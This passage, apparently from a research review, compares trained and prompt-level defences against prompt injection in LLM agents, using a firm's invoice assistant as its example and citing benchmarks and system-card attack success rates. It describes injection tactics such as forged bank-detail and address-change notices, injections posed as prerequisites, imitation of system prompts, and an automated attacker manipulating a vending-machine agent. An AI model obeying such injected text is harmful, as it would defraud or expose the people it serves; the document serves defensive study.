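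An agent that treats tool results purely as information will fail at tasks that require it to follow instructions in those results. The rule that Wallace and colleagues used in 2024 has this drawback, which they named as something to refine. The drawback is visible on AgentDyn, the benchmark that includes helpful instructions from third parties. In an experiment that used a public dataset of tool calls, training on fixed answers lowered Gemma's score on AgentDyn's harmless tasks from 61.7% to 17.5%, while DPO lowered it to 48.6%.

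RAISED, the method that Dhouib and colleagues propose, trains the model to do with an injection present what it would have done without one. It works in four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents small tasks, each with a simulated environment, working tools, a user's request and code that checks for success. In many of them, the agent can succeed only by acting on guidance from a tool.
2. The frozen copy attempts the tasks. The researchers keep the successful runs and record its probabilities for the next token at every point where it wrote something.
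3. The frozen copy writes injections for some of the tool results, without seeing the user's request.
4. A trainable copy reads the same runs, about half of them with the injections added, and learns to match the recorded probabilities.

In some of the tasks, the legitimate guidance is worded like a typical injection, so the model cannot succeed by rejecting everything that sounds like an attack. Ye and colleagues identified this weakness in models that rely on wording.

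The loss uses the same divergence as the drift measurements:

L(θ) = E Σᵢ D(qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ))

- θ stands for the weights of the trainable copy, which are what the training adjusts.
- E is the average over the recorded runs, of which there were 10,000 for each model.
- The sum covers each position *i* at which the model wrote a token. It leaves out the text of the tool results and the user's request.
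- qᵢ is the frozen copy's recorded prediction at that position, which it always made from clean text.
- h′ᵢ is everything that the trainable copy has read up to that position, with or without the injections.
- p_θ(· | h′ᵢ) is the trainable copy's own prediction from that text.

Suppose the next token determines which account to pay, and the frozen copy gave the supplier's account a probability of 90% on the clean invoice. If the hidden line lowers the trainable copy's probability to 50%, and all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.37. It falls to zero when the trainable copy returns to 90%. On a clean invoice, the same term penalises any movement away from the original 90%, which limits drift.

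In the controlled comparison, training with this loss produced a drift of 0.0010, about 29 times lower than DPO's. The RAISED models finished every task in the examples of agents stopping early. On AgentDojo, the method cut the attack success rate against Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%. Some of the benefit came from the choice of tasks. When the researchers stopped steering the generated tasks towards situations such as acting on a tool's guidance, Gemma's score on AgentDyn's harmless tasks fell from 60.0% to 56.7%.

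The method preserves the original model's mistakes along with its abilities. A forged notice of a supplier's new bank details would probably also remain difficult, because it looks so much like the guidance the training encourages the agent to use. Dhouib and colleagues claim resistance only to static attacks. They also tried an adaptive attack, but for most models and defences its automated search never found a partial success to build on, and they rightly do not count that failure as evidence of security.

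### Training against a live attacker

StruQ, SecAlign and RAISED all prepare their attacks before the defensive training starts. Adversarial training, an older technique from research on image classifiers, instead looks for new attacks as the model changes:

min over θ of E[max over x of L(θ, x)]

For each example, the inner step finds the attack x that produces the highest loss on the current model. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss. In SecAlign, Chen and colleagues replaced the inner step with simple fixed attacks because the gradient search for x took more than 30 minutes per example.

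Training against a fixed list of attacks differs in kind from training against a live attacker because the list runs out. Once the model resists every attack on the list, the training has almost nothing left to correct, even if the model has only learned a shortcut. SecAlign's shortcut of ignoring the last instruction worked perfectly against a list in which every injection came last. A live attacker that can see the model's responses would try other positions, and each success would become a new training example. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that finding attacks on a fixed model and patching it afterwards leaves defenders permanently behind.

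In 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for succeeding and for trying attacks that differed from its earlier ones. By December 2025, OpenAI was using such attackers to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

In IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model. The attacker wrote a message, saw whether the current version of GPT-5-Mini broke a rule, and revised the message within a limited number of attempts. The attacker's weights stayed frozen, but its attacks became harder because it was working against an improving model. To discourage blanket refusal, the training included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Resistance to human attackers rose from 63.8%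 to 88.2%. In ordinary conversation, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

OpenAI also trained the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self-play" method in which one attacker faces a varied group of defender models, all learning at the same time. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so a defender gains nothing by refusing to work. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, and the attacker has to find new ones.

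OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write injections for training GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026. The attacker had already trained against many defenders. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also studies attackers and defenders that adapt to each other.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports two tests outside the training scenarios. The first recreated a published competition in which people wrote indirect injections. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. These are shares of scenarios, so the success rate of a single attempt could be much lower.

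In the second test, GPT-Red attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls. It achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed, had the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. A real attacker may not have such a close copy to practise on, although anyone who can buy the same commercial assistant would have something similar.

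GPT-5.6 resists nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, but OpenAI trained it against that attacker, so this shows less about how it would fare against a different one. Hardly any deployers could repeat this method, because OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. By contrast, a deployer could run SecAlign on a few GPUs. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that criminals cannot use it.

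### What the training needs from the deployer

A model trained to rank instructions by source depends on the scaffolding to label the source correctly. *Meta-SecAlign* explicitly assumes that the agent identifies how far each input can be trusted and gives it the right role. If the contractor's code pastes the invoice into the same message as the firm's request, the hidden line gets the same role and authority as that request.

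In 2024, Wallace and colleagues noted that developers of summarising tools typically put the instruction and the text to summarise in one message. They advised putting the instruction in the system message and the text in a separate user message. For an agent with tools, the invoice belongs in the tool role or, with Meta-SecAlign, in a special role for untrusted input. Notes that the agent saves for later need the same care. If the assistant summarises an invoice and the scaffolding loads that summary into the next day's system prompt, any injected instruction that remains in the summary would move from the lowest priority to the highest.

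When developers train a model to obey privileged roles, they also make it more likely to obey text that is given such a role by mistake. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary chat data adds to the effect of this deliberate training, because models in that data nearly always obey the system prompt. SecAlign's models need the exact prompt format used in their training and may perform unpredictably with any other. Deployers that run open-weight models also have to block forged role tags.

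The deployer also has to avoid undoing the training. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and the contractor might do this to help the assistant handle the firm's invoices better. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) cites earlier work in which as few as 100 harmful examples compromised a model's safety training. It also finds that how well this training survives depends heavily on the data the developer used for it. According to *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), filtering out harmful examples is not enough, because data that is not overtly harmful can also shift the model. Testing the fine-tuned model only on its new task will not reveal the damage.

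Both papers study refusals of harmful requests, so applying their results to prompt injection is an inference. Still, there is reason to expect the same problem if the contractor's examples put the invoice and the request in one message and reward the model for doing what the text asks. Such examples repeat the ordinary instruction tuning that StruQ blames for the vulnerability.

Developers can use the method in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* to make a model's safety training more durable before any customer fine-tunes it, without access to the customer's data. But only the contractor controls the format of the fine-tuning examples. It should keep invoices in the data role, include some invoices that contain injections, paired with correct answers, and repeat the attack tests on the fine-tuned model before the firm uses it.

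## Prompt-level and trained defences in the same tests

Most of the figures so far come from tests of one kind of defence, each with its own model and attacks, so they can't show whether a prompt or training contributes more. A few researchers have tested both kinds against the same attacks. Their results bear directly on who should do the work, because the contractor can add a prompt in an afternoon, while training a closed model is mostly up to its developer.

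### Static attacks on three open models

Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with Meta-SecAlign's method, two prompt-level defences and a filter, all on the same models. They used delimiters for spotlighting. The filter, a small classifier from Meta called PromptGuard 2, reads each tool result separately and replaces the entire result with a notice if it detects an injection. The table gives percentages on AgentDojo, where all the attacks are static.

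| Defence | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: utility under attack | Gemma: benign utility | Nemotron: attack success | Nemotron: utility under attack | Nemotron: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 64.0 | 84.5 | 11.7 | 39.9 | 48.5 |
| Sandwiching | 34.1 | 64.4 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 39.0 | 44.3 |
| Spotlighting | 43.9 | 55.8 | 80.4 | 11.4 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1 | 42.9 | 84.5 | 5.7 | 35.2 | 49.5 |
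| Meta-SecAlign's method | 1.1 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 4.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
| RAISED | 1.0 | 80.5 | 83.5 | 0.5 | 46.4 | 50.2 |

On Gemma, either kind of training stopped nearly all of the attacks, while the defensive prompts stopped few or none. Attack success was 4.4 points higher with spotlighting than without it. That rise could be due to chance, because Dhouib and colleagues ran each prompt only once, whereas they averaged the trained defences over three training runs. Still, these figures show no benefit from spotlighting.

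The trained models also completed more of the user's tasks under attack than undefended Gemma did, because an agent that ignores an injection carries on with its work. The filter lowered task completion under attack, because removing a tool result also removes its legitimate content. In the firm's case, the filter would block the fraudulent payment but also hide every genuine invoice in the same tool result.

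The gap is narrower on Nemotron, where sandwiching nearly halved attack success, to 6.3%, compared with 4.0% for Meta-SecAlign's method. Nemotron's low attack success rate without a defence is probably partly due to weak ability, since it completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. On InjecAgent, another benchmark with 1,054 cases, attack success fell from 26.7% without a defence to 7.0% with sandwiching, 6.4% with Meta-SecAlign's method and 3.5% with RAISED.

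InjecAgent would have been little use for comparing defences on Gemma, because the undefended model already resisted 99% of its basic attacks. On AgentDyn, attacks against the same undefended model succeeded 53.4% of the time. Neither defensive prompt lowered that rate, but it was below 2% for both versions of the model trained to resist injection.

Sandwiching lowers scores on harmless tasks more than one would expect from the AgentDojo figures. Gemma's score on BFCL fell from 57.0 to 33.0. Nemotron's fell from 30.0 to 19.0 on BFCL and from 21.3 to 12.9 on WorkBench, a set of office tasks. With RAISED, neither model lost more than a point on either benchmark.

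The tests may have favoured training over prompting because they used delimiters, which Hines and colleagues consider the weakest form of spotlighting. Datamarking or encoding might have done better. The tests may also have favoured RAISED over its closest rival. Dhouib and colleagues, who designed RAISED, trained the rival for one pass over about 5,000 examples, while the original recipe used several passes over 51,000. They explain that longer training mostly made Gemma less capable without making it much safer. On Gemma, the gap between the trained defences and the prompts is far too large for either choice to explain easily, but the gap between the two trained defences is less certain.

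The ranking changed on a third model, Qwen3.8-27B. Without a defence, attacks on it succeeded only 5.8% of the time on AgentDojo. Spotlighting and RAISED each cut that to 0.9%, and utility under attack was slightly higher with spotlighting, at 85.4% against 84.1%. The attack success rate was 1.9% with Meta-SecAlign's method and 3.8% with sandwiching. On AgentDyn, spotlighting cut the rate from 4.2% to 0.5%, and RAISED cut it to 0.1%. Sandwiching also reduced performance on harmless tasks less than it had on Gemma, lowering the BFCL score by 4 points rather than 24.

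A deployer using Qwen could therefore get about as much protection from a pair of marks and a sentence as from further training. The models differ in size, architecture and training, so the comparison can't isolate why the marks worked on one and not on the other. The most likely reason is that Qwen's developer had already trained it to respect such rules. That would fit the result from Yang and colleagues, where a one-line warning stopped every attack on one model and none on another. Dhouib and colleagues did not test spotlighting on top of RAISED, although a deployer would normally add a prompt to a well-trained model.

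### The same prompts on commercial models

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested the same prompts on different models. Each of the 45 tasks asked the model to draw a conclusion, such as a fund's risk rating, from a synthetic financial, legal or general document, while the attacker wanted a different conclusion. The blunt attack inserted text ordering the model to ignore its earlier instructions. For the disguised attack, another model read the document and wrote the injection in the document's own vocabulary, for instance as an extra comment from an analyst. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with each figure based on 90 trials from two runs of the 45 tasks.

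| Attack and defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, no defence | 0.0 | 21.1 | 38.9 |
| Blunt, spotlighting | 0.0 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| Disguised, no defence | 14.4 | 22.2 | 21.1 |
| Disguised, spotlighting | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| Disguised, sandwiching | 8.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| Disguised, both prompts | 4.4 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Disguised, paraphrasing | 4.4 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

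Spotlighting halved the success rate of disguised attacks on Claude Haiku but had no effect on Llama. Pai attributes this to Llama's weaker instruction-following, because its answers in the failed trials never referred to the marks that spotlighting adds. On Gemini, spotlighting worked well against blunt attacks but barely at all against disguised ones, so a deployer that tested it only on the familiar wording of blunt attacks would have greatly overestimated its protection.

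The samples are small. Haiku's fall from 14.4% to 6.7% means 6 successful attacks instead of 13. If spotlighting had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 14% of the time (Fisher's exact test). In PARSE, Pai's test on real documents, the benefit of delimiters on the same model was not statistically significant either. Both results suggest a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. Claude Haiku also judged whether each attack had succeeded, and no person checked its verdicts.

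The financial documents are the most similar to the firm's invoices, and attacks succeeded most often on them, at rates of 27% to 33% without a defence. Spotlighting cut the rate on Haiku from 26.7% to 13.3%, left Gemini's at 30.0%, and raised Llama's from 33.3% to 43.3%. Each rate comes from only 30 trials, so Llama's rise is three more successful attacks.

Paraphrasing did better than either marking method. Claude Haiku first rewrote each document in neutral language, and the agent read only the rewritten version. A deployer can add this step to any model, and Pai says it adds one or two seconds and costs less than a third of a cent per document. It seems to work by removing the authoritative phrasing that the disguised attacks depend on. For the invoice assistant, the contractor would have to make sure that the rewriting did not alter account numbers. A faithful paraphrase would also leave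 a false account number in place.

### Attacks optimised for the task

In the comparisons above, nobody revised an attack after seeing it fail. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built stronger attacks from three existing benchmarks of agent work: AppWorld (personal apps such as email and payments), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). An attacker model was given the user's task and a record of the agent completing it without an injection. It then wrote an injection and revised it in response to the agent's behaviour for up to 12 rounds. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was both the attacker and the agent.

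Wang and colleagues also distinguished injections from ordinary lies. Under their definition, people who supply information for a task are allowed to influence the parts of it that are theirs to decide. So a biller who inflates the amount on its own invoice is manipulating data, but a stranger whose email makes the agent change that amount is carrying out an injection. A model that resisted every injection could therefore still pay an inflated bill.

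Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time on AppWorld, 45.9% on VitaBench and 44.4% on Terminal-Bench. Sandwiching lowered these rates to 20.8%, 24.7% and 22.2%, and spotlighting lowered them to 25.0%, 20.0% and 37.8%. Sandwiching also lowered the agent's score on harmless tasks by 7 to 13 points, and spotlighting lowered it by 2 to 4. Both prompts therefore helped DeepSeek considerably more than Gemma, even though these attacks were stronger.

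Meta-SecAlign, the only trained defence in the comparison, had much lower attack success rates than the others (2.1% on AppWorld and 11.8% on VitaBench), partly because it often failed before it reached the document that contained the injection. It ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than DeepSeek, and scored only 22.9% and 13.6% on the harmless tasks, compared with 82.5% and 96.0% for undefended DeepSeek. It reached the injected document in at most 4 of the 48 AppWorld attacks and 28 of the 85 VitaBench attacks. Of those attacks, one succeeded on AppWorld (25.0%) and ten on VitaBench (35.7%).

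Counted the same way, the VitaBench rates were 25.3% for sandwiching and 20.5% for spotlighting. This is not evidence that the prompts work better than training, because Wang and colleagues did not test the Llama model without Meta-SecAlign, so the effect of the training is unknown. The headline figures are not evidence in favour of training either, because an agent that never opens the invoice cannot be affected by an injection inside it.

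One VitaBench attack got past Meta-SecAlign and both prompt defences. The attacker controlled a merchant's product name and used it to plant a false notice that the customer's delivery address had changed. The agent sent the order to the attacker's address. Spotlighting tells the model to treat a tool result as data, and the model did roughly that, but the data was false. A forged notice of a supplier's new bank details would exploit the same gap, because neither marking the tool result nor repeating the request shows whether the sender has the right to change those details.

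Wang and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but they appear to have optimised each text against the undefended agent and then reused it against every defence. The attacks were therefore closely tailored to the task and the model, but probably not to the defence. That would help explain why sandwiching still stopped about half of them on all three benchmarks, and why spotlighting stopped about half on AppWorld and VitaBench. On Terminal-Bench, spotlighting stopped only about 15%.

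### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues also let the attacker adapt to the defence. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded against spotlighting and sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly revised the most effective attacks, raised the success rate above 95% against both defences.

The same kind of search raised attack success against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case the researchers tried, usually by imitating the system prompt, a tactic StruQ's delimiters are supposed to defeat. The search also beat the PromptGuard filter, which is from the same family as the filter tested on Gemma, more than 90% of the time.

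In an online contest with over 500 participants, people also broke the prompt-level defences, producing 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with the automated search on a selected set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants collectively succeeded in all.

Many successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a step that had to be completed before the user's task. Sandwiching cannot contradict this, because repeating a request such as "process today's invoices" only gives the agent another reason to complete the supposed prerequisite. It is also hard to train a model to resist these injections, because a useful agent has to comply with genuine prerequisites.

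The experiments show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks does not imply real robustness, whether the defence is a prompt or this kind of training. Nasr and colleagues are more critical of prompts in one respect, because they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with a prompt in place and those that worked without one. But success rates for fixed attacks are still the relevant figures for judging the risk from a fraudster who sends one fixed text to many firms, provided the text resembles those in the benchmark.

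The results also don't show whether a different kind of training would withstand attack. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train models on attacks prepared in advance. In research on image classifiers, according to Nasr and colleagues, only training that searches for new attacks as it runs has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the search. The closest equivalent among the 12 defences they tested was Data Sentinel, a detector trained against an attacker that tries to evade it, and the adaptive attack bypassed it in every case. But a detector is not an agent's main model, and OpenAI's training with GPT-Red, which does use a live attacker on a large scale, came later.

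Nasr and colleagues say that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, so the 95% and 96% do not establish a ranking or show that prompts and training are equally strong. They chose whichever attack seemed most likely to break each defence and generally followed the evaluation in its original paper, so the models and tasks differ. They also did not account for the effort each attack took. Spotlighting and Meta-SecAlign could both end up near 95% even if the search needed 20 attempts against the first and 20,000 against the second, a difference that would matter a great deal to a fraudster with a limited budget. The contest totals do not provide a reliable ranking either, because they depend on how many people attacked each defence and for how long.

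### Whether prompts add less as training improves

If developers keep improving their training, a deployer's prompt may have less to fix. The best direct evidence comes from a test with no attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often agents caused harm nobody had asked for while working in email, messaging, sales and project-management software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely.

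OpenAI ran every model with and without a written confirmation policy, which lists the actions that require the user's approval, such as purchases and certain messages. The policy is a prompt-level measure because it only adds text to the model's input. The table gives the percentage of cases with each kind of harm for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

| Harm | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
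|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those measured | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy removed 57% of the harmful outcomes for Sol but only 12% for Astra. For two smaller models from Sol's generation, the reductions were 63% and 58%. Astra without the policy also did better than Sol with it. The likely explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it already does much of what the policy requires.

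The policy still cut Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions by more than a third, from 6.8% to 4.3%, but did not reduce its rate of data exfiltration. The overall figure does not show this difference, which matters for the invoice assistant. A contractor whose agent makes payments would have good reason to keep such a policy even with the better model.

The injection tests do not show the same decline. Spotlighting helped most there on the models that already resisted best. It removed about 84% of successful attacks on Qwen, which resisted well, and none on Gemma, which did not. It removed about half of the disguised attacks on Claude Haiku and none on Llama.

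Both patterns could be true. A prompt works only if the model has learned to follow it, so better training may at first make prompts more effective. Once training stops nearly every attack, few are left for the prompt to stop. Claude Haiku had reached that point with the blunt attacks, which never succeeded even without a defence. This explanation is a guess, based on comparing models that differ in many other ways. A proper test would run the same injections on successive models from one developer, with and without the same prompt, and let the attacker adapt each time.

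A small reduction in percentage points can still be worthwhile. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 100 of them would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success at Qwen's undefended rate of 5.8%, and about a 60% chance at the 0.9% that spotlighting achieved. Astra's drop from 3.4% to 3.0% in the test of unintended harm would reduce the attacker's chance only from 97% to 95%.

Even on Astra, rewording a policy has reduced problems that remained after training. OpenAI uses the model to run "dots", always-on agents that read new email and messages without waiting for a request. Human testers who attacked the agents with prompt injections found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised the confirmation policy, which mitigated the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the agent never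 to ask permission.

In that case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer. It had trained the model to follow confirmation policies and could set the policy's priority in the software around the model. A contractor who writes a policy for Astra benefits from the same training, but would have to test whether the model follows the contractor's wording as reliably as OpenAI's.

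## How much resistance developers now deliver, and what is left to deployers

A contractor choosing a model can look up its resistance to prompt injection in the developer's system card, the document that reports tests of a new model. The attack success rates there are hard to interpret without knowing where the agent worked (coding, a browser, a computer's graphical interface, or tools such as email), how many attempts the attacker had, and which safeguards outside the model's weights were on.

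### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's internal test uses indirect injections from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of them, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

Astra has an advantage in this test because OpenAI trained it with the same method of attack. A second set of figures comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that built a benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. The attacks come from public competitions like the one described in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a paper co-written by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants wrote injections that would make agents take harmful actions that are hard to reverse, such as leaking or deleting data or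 sending money. Gray Swan built a static set of attacks from these by removing duplicates and keeping those that worked on many models.

On 1,810 of these attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. That is a threefold improvement, much less than on OpenAI's own test. The improvement is smaller partly because counting any success in 15 attempts narrows the gap between models, but Astra's training against GPT-Red probably explains some of the difference between the tests too. OpenAI ran this test on a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", so the 8.5% may partly reflect safeguards outside the model's weights.

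Other models in the same family can be much weaker. According to the trade news report *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If both models faced the same attacks, that is about 14 times Astra's rate.

### Claude, surface by surface

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results for an earlier Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic ran the Claude models without additional safeguards.

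The same card has a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. The attack success rate "hit zero percent", as The Decoder reported, but only with "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines two safeguards outside the model: probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, no failures in 129 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

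In September, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1's attack success rates were 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. Opus 5's rates on this set were 0.4% and 4.8%, about double its July figures. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface. The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% there, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The attacks differ between surfaces, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they still give the contractor some reason to connect the invoice assistant to the bank through a dedicated tool instead of letting it click through the bank's website.

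The card also reports tests with stronger attackers. For coding and computer use, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, practised on the test scenarios themselves and then had 200 attempts at each. For the browser, professional testers wrote attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. "On" means that probes were active for coding and computer use, and that auto mode was active for the browser.

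| Surface | Fable 5.1, off | Fable 5.1, on | Opus 5, off | Opus 5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade (40 scenarios) | 9.26 (31) | 2.05 (18) | 2.68 (27) | 0.39 (11) |
| Coding, stronger Shade (40) | 56.87 (38) | 12.80 (36) | 90.93 (40) | 18.21 (40) |
| Computer use, Shade (14) | 0.07 (2) | 0.07 (2) | 0.18 (1) | 0.18 (1) |
| Browser, human-written attacks (110) | 2.64 (10) | 0 (0) | 2.09 (7) | 0 (0) |

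The stronger Shade was trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. Even with probes on, it eventually succeeded in 36 of Fable 5.1's 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive, because real attackers don't know the target deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. That description is fair for an assistant that one contractor built for one firm, but less so for a commercial assistant that an attacker can buy.

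Results for older models show how much measured resistance depends on the attacker. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. Seven months later, the stronger attacker Shade broke every coding scenario on the newer Opus 5. Opus 5 is almost certainly not the weaker model, because it improved on its predecessors in most other tests. In a graphical interface, a single attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers broke 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5's computer-use results in the table are far better.

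Fable 5.1's coding figures also include failures by an older model, Opus 4.8. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects possible misuse for hacking, it can pass the request to Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came from these requests and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous ones. A safeguard against misuse by the user therefore made the system more vulnerable to injection. Outside coding, fewer than 10% of requests in Gray Swan's benchmark went to the older model, so an invoice assistant should be less affected.

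Both companies released newer models in November, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A contractor should look up the exact model it intends to buy, since results can change considerably between versions.

### Why the figures do not rank developers

Astra's 8.5% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% aren't directly comparable, though both come from Gray Swan sets of about 1,800 attacks. OpenAI tested a version with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic left its injection safeguards off and its misuse classifiers on. Anthropic notes that in its comparisons of Claude with competitors, Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public endpoints, which may include extra safeguards.

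Benchmark scores also depend on where the attacks came from. Contestants tailor their injections to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on a benchmark built from those injections. Anthropic's September card leaves out models that contestants had targeted, and its July card warns that the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable for this reason.

Changing the attack set can reverse how models from one developer rank on resistance. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates for GPT-Red's indirect attacks of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Luna the most resistant. In Anthropic's July card, Gray Swan's attacks had 15-attempt success rates of 20.0% against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Similarly, Anthropic's Opus 5 did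 better than its Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's attacks but worse in the browser test without safeguards.

Comparisons between versions tested in the same way are more reliable than comparisons between developers. The cards are good evidence that Astra resists injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5 better than Opus 4.8, but poor evidence about whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would be safer for reading invoices.

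### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models from many developers on the same tasks. PromptArmor is a security vendor that sells to companies worried about AI risk, so it benefits commercially from high attack success rates, and it advertises this benchmark as having the highest rates on leading models. The test is still useful because it comes from outside the model developers, who have an incentive to report low rates.

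PromptArmor took professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. In one kind of task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker might try to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate a system. The table gives selected results at five attempts, with 95% confidence intervals.

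| Model | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4 ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6 ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0 ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0 ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4 ± 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0 ± 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4 ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4 ± 4.0 |

Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol here too, by slightly more than fourfold. The Claude models led Gray Swan's benchmark in Anthropic's cards, but here Google's two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates. Google says its internal team constantly attacks Gemini with automated tools, and that this has significantly improved Gemini's protection against indirect injection. The intervals for Astra, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 overlap so much that their order means little. Gemini 4 Carbon's advantage over the Claude models is clearer, at least on these attacks.

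The gap between the best and worst models is much wider than the disagreement between benchmarks about the best ones. A contractor that switched from Grok 4.5 to any of the top five models would block most of the attacks that succeeded in this test, without writing any defence of its own. Upgrading within a product line is less reliable, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3.

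### What repeated attempts add

If attempts were independent, Opus 5's July rate of 0.2% per attempt would give an attacker about a 3.0% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁵) of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Anthropic reported 2.0% for 15 attempts.

Rounding could explain most of that gap, because a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. But it can't explain the gap in the same card's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, but the reported figure was 20.0%.

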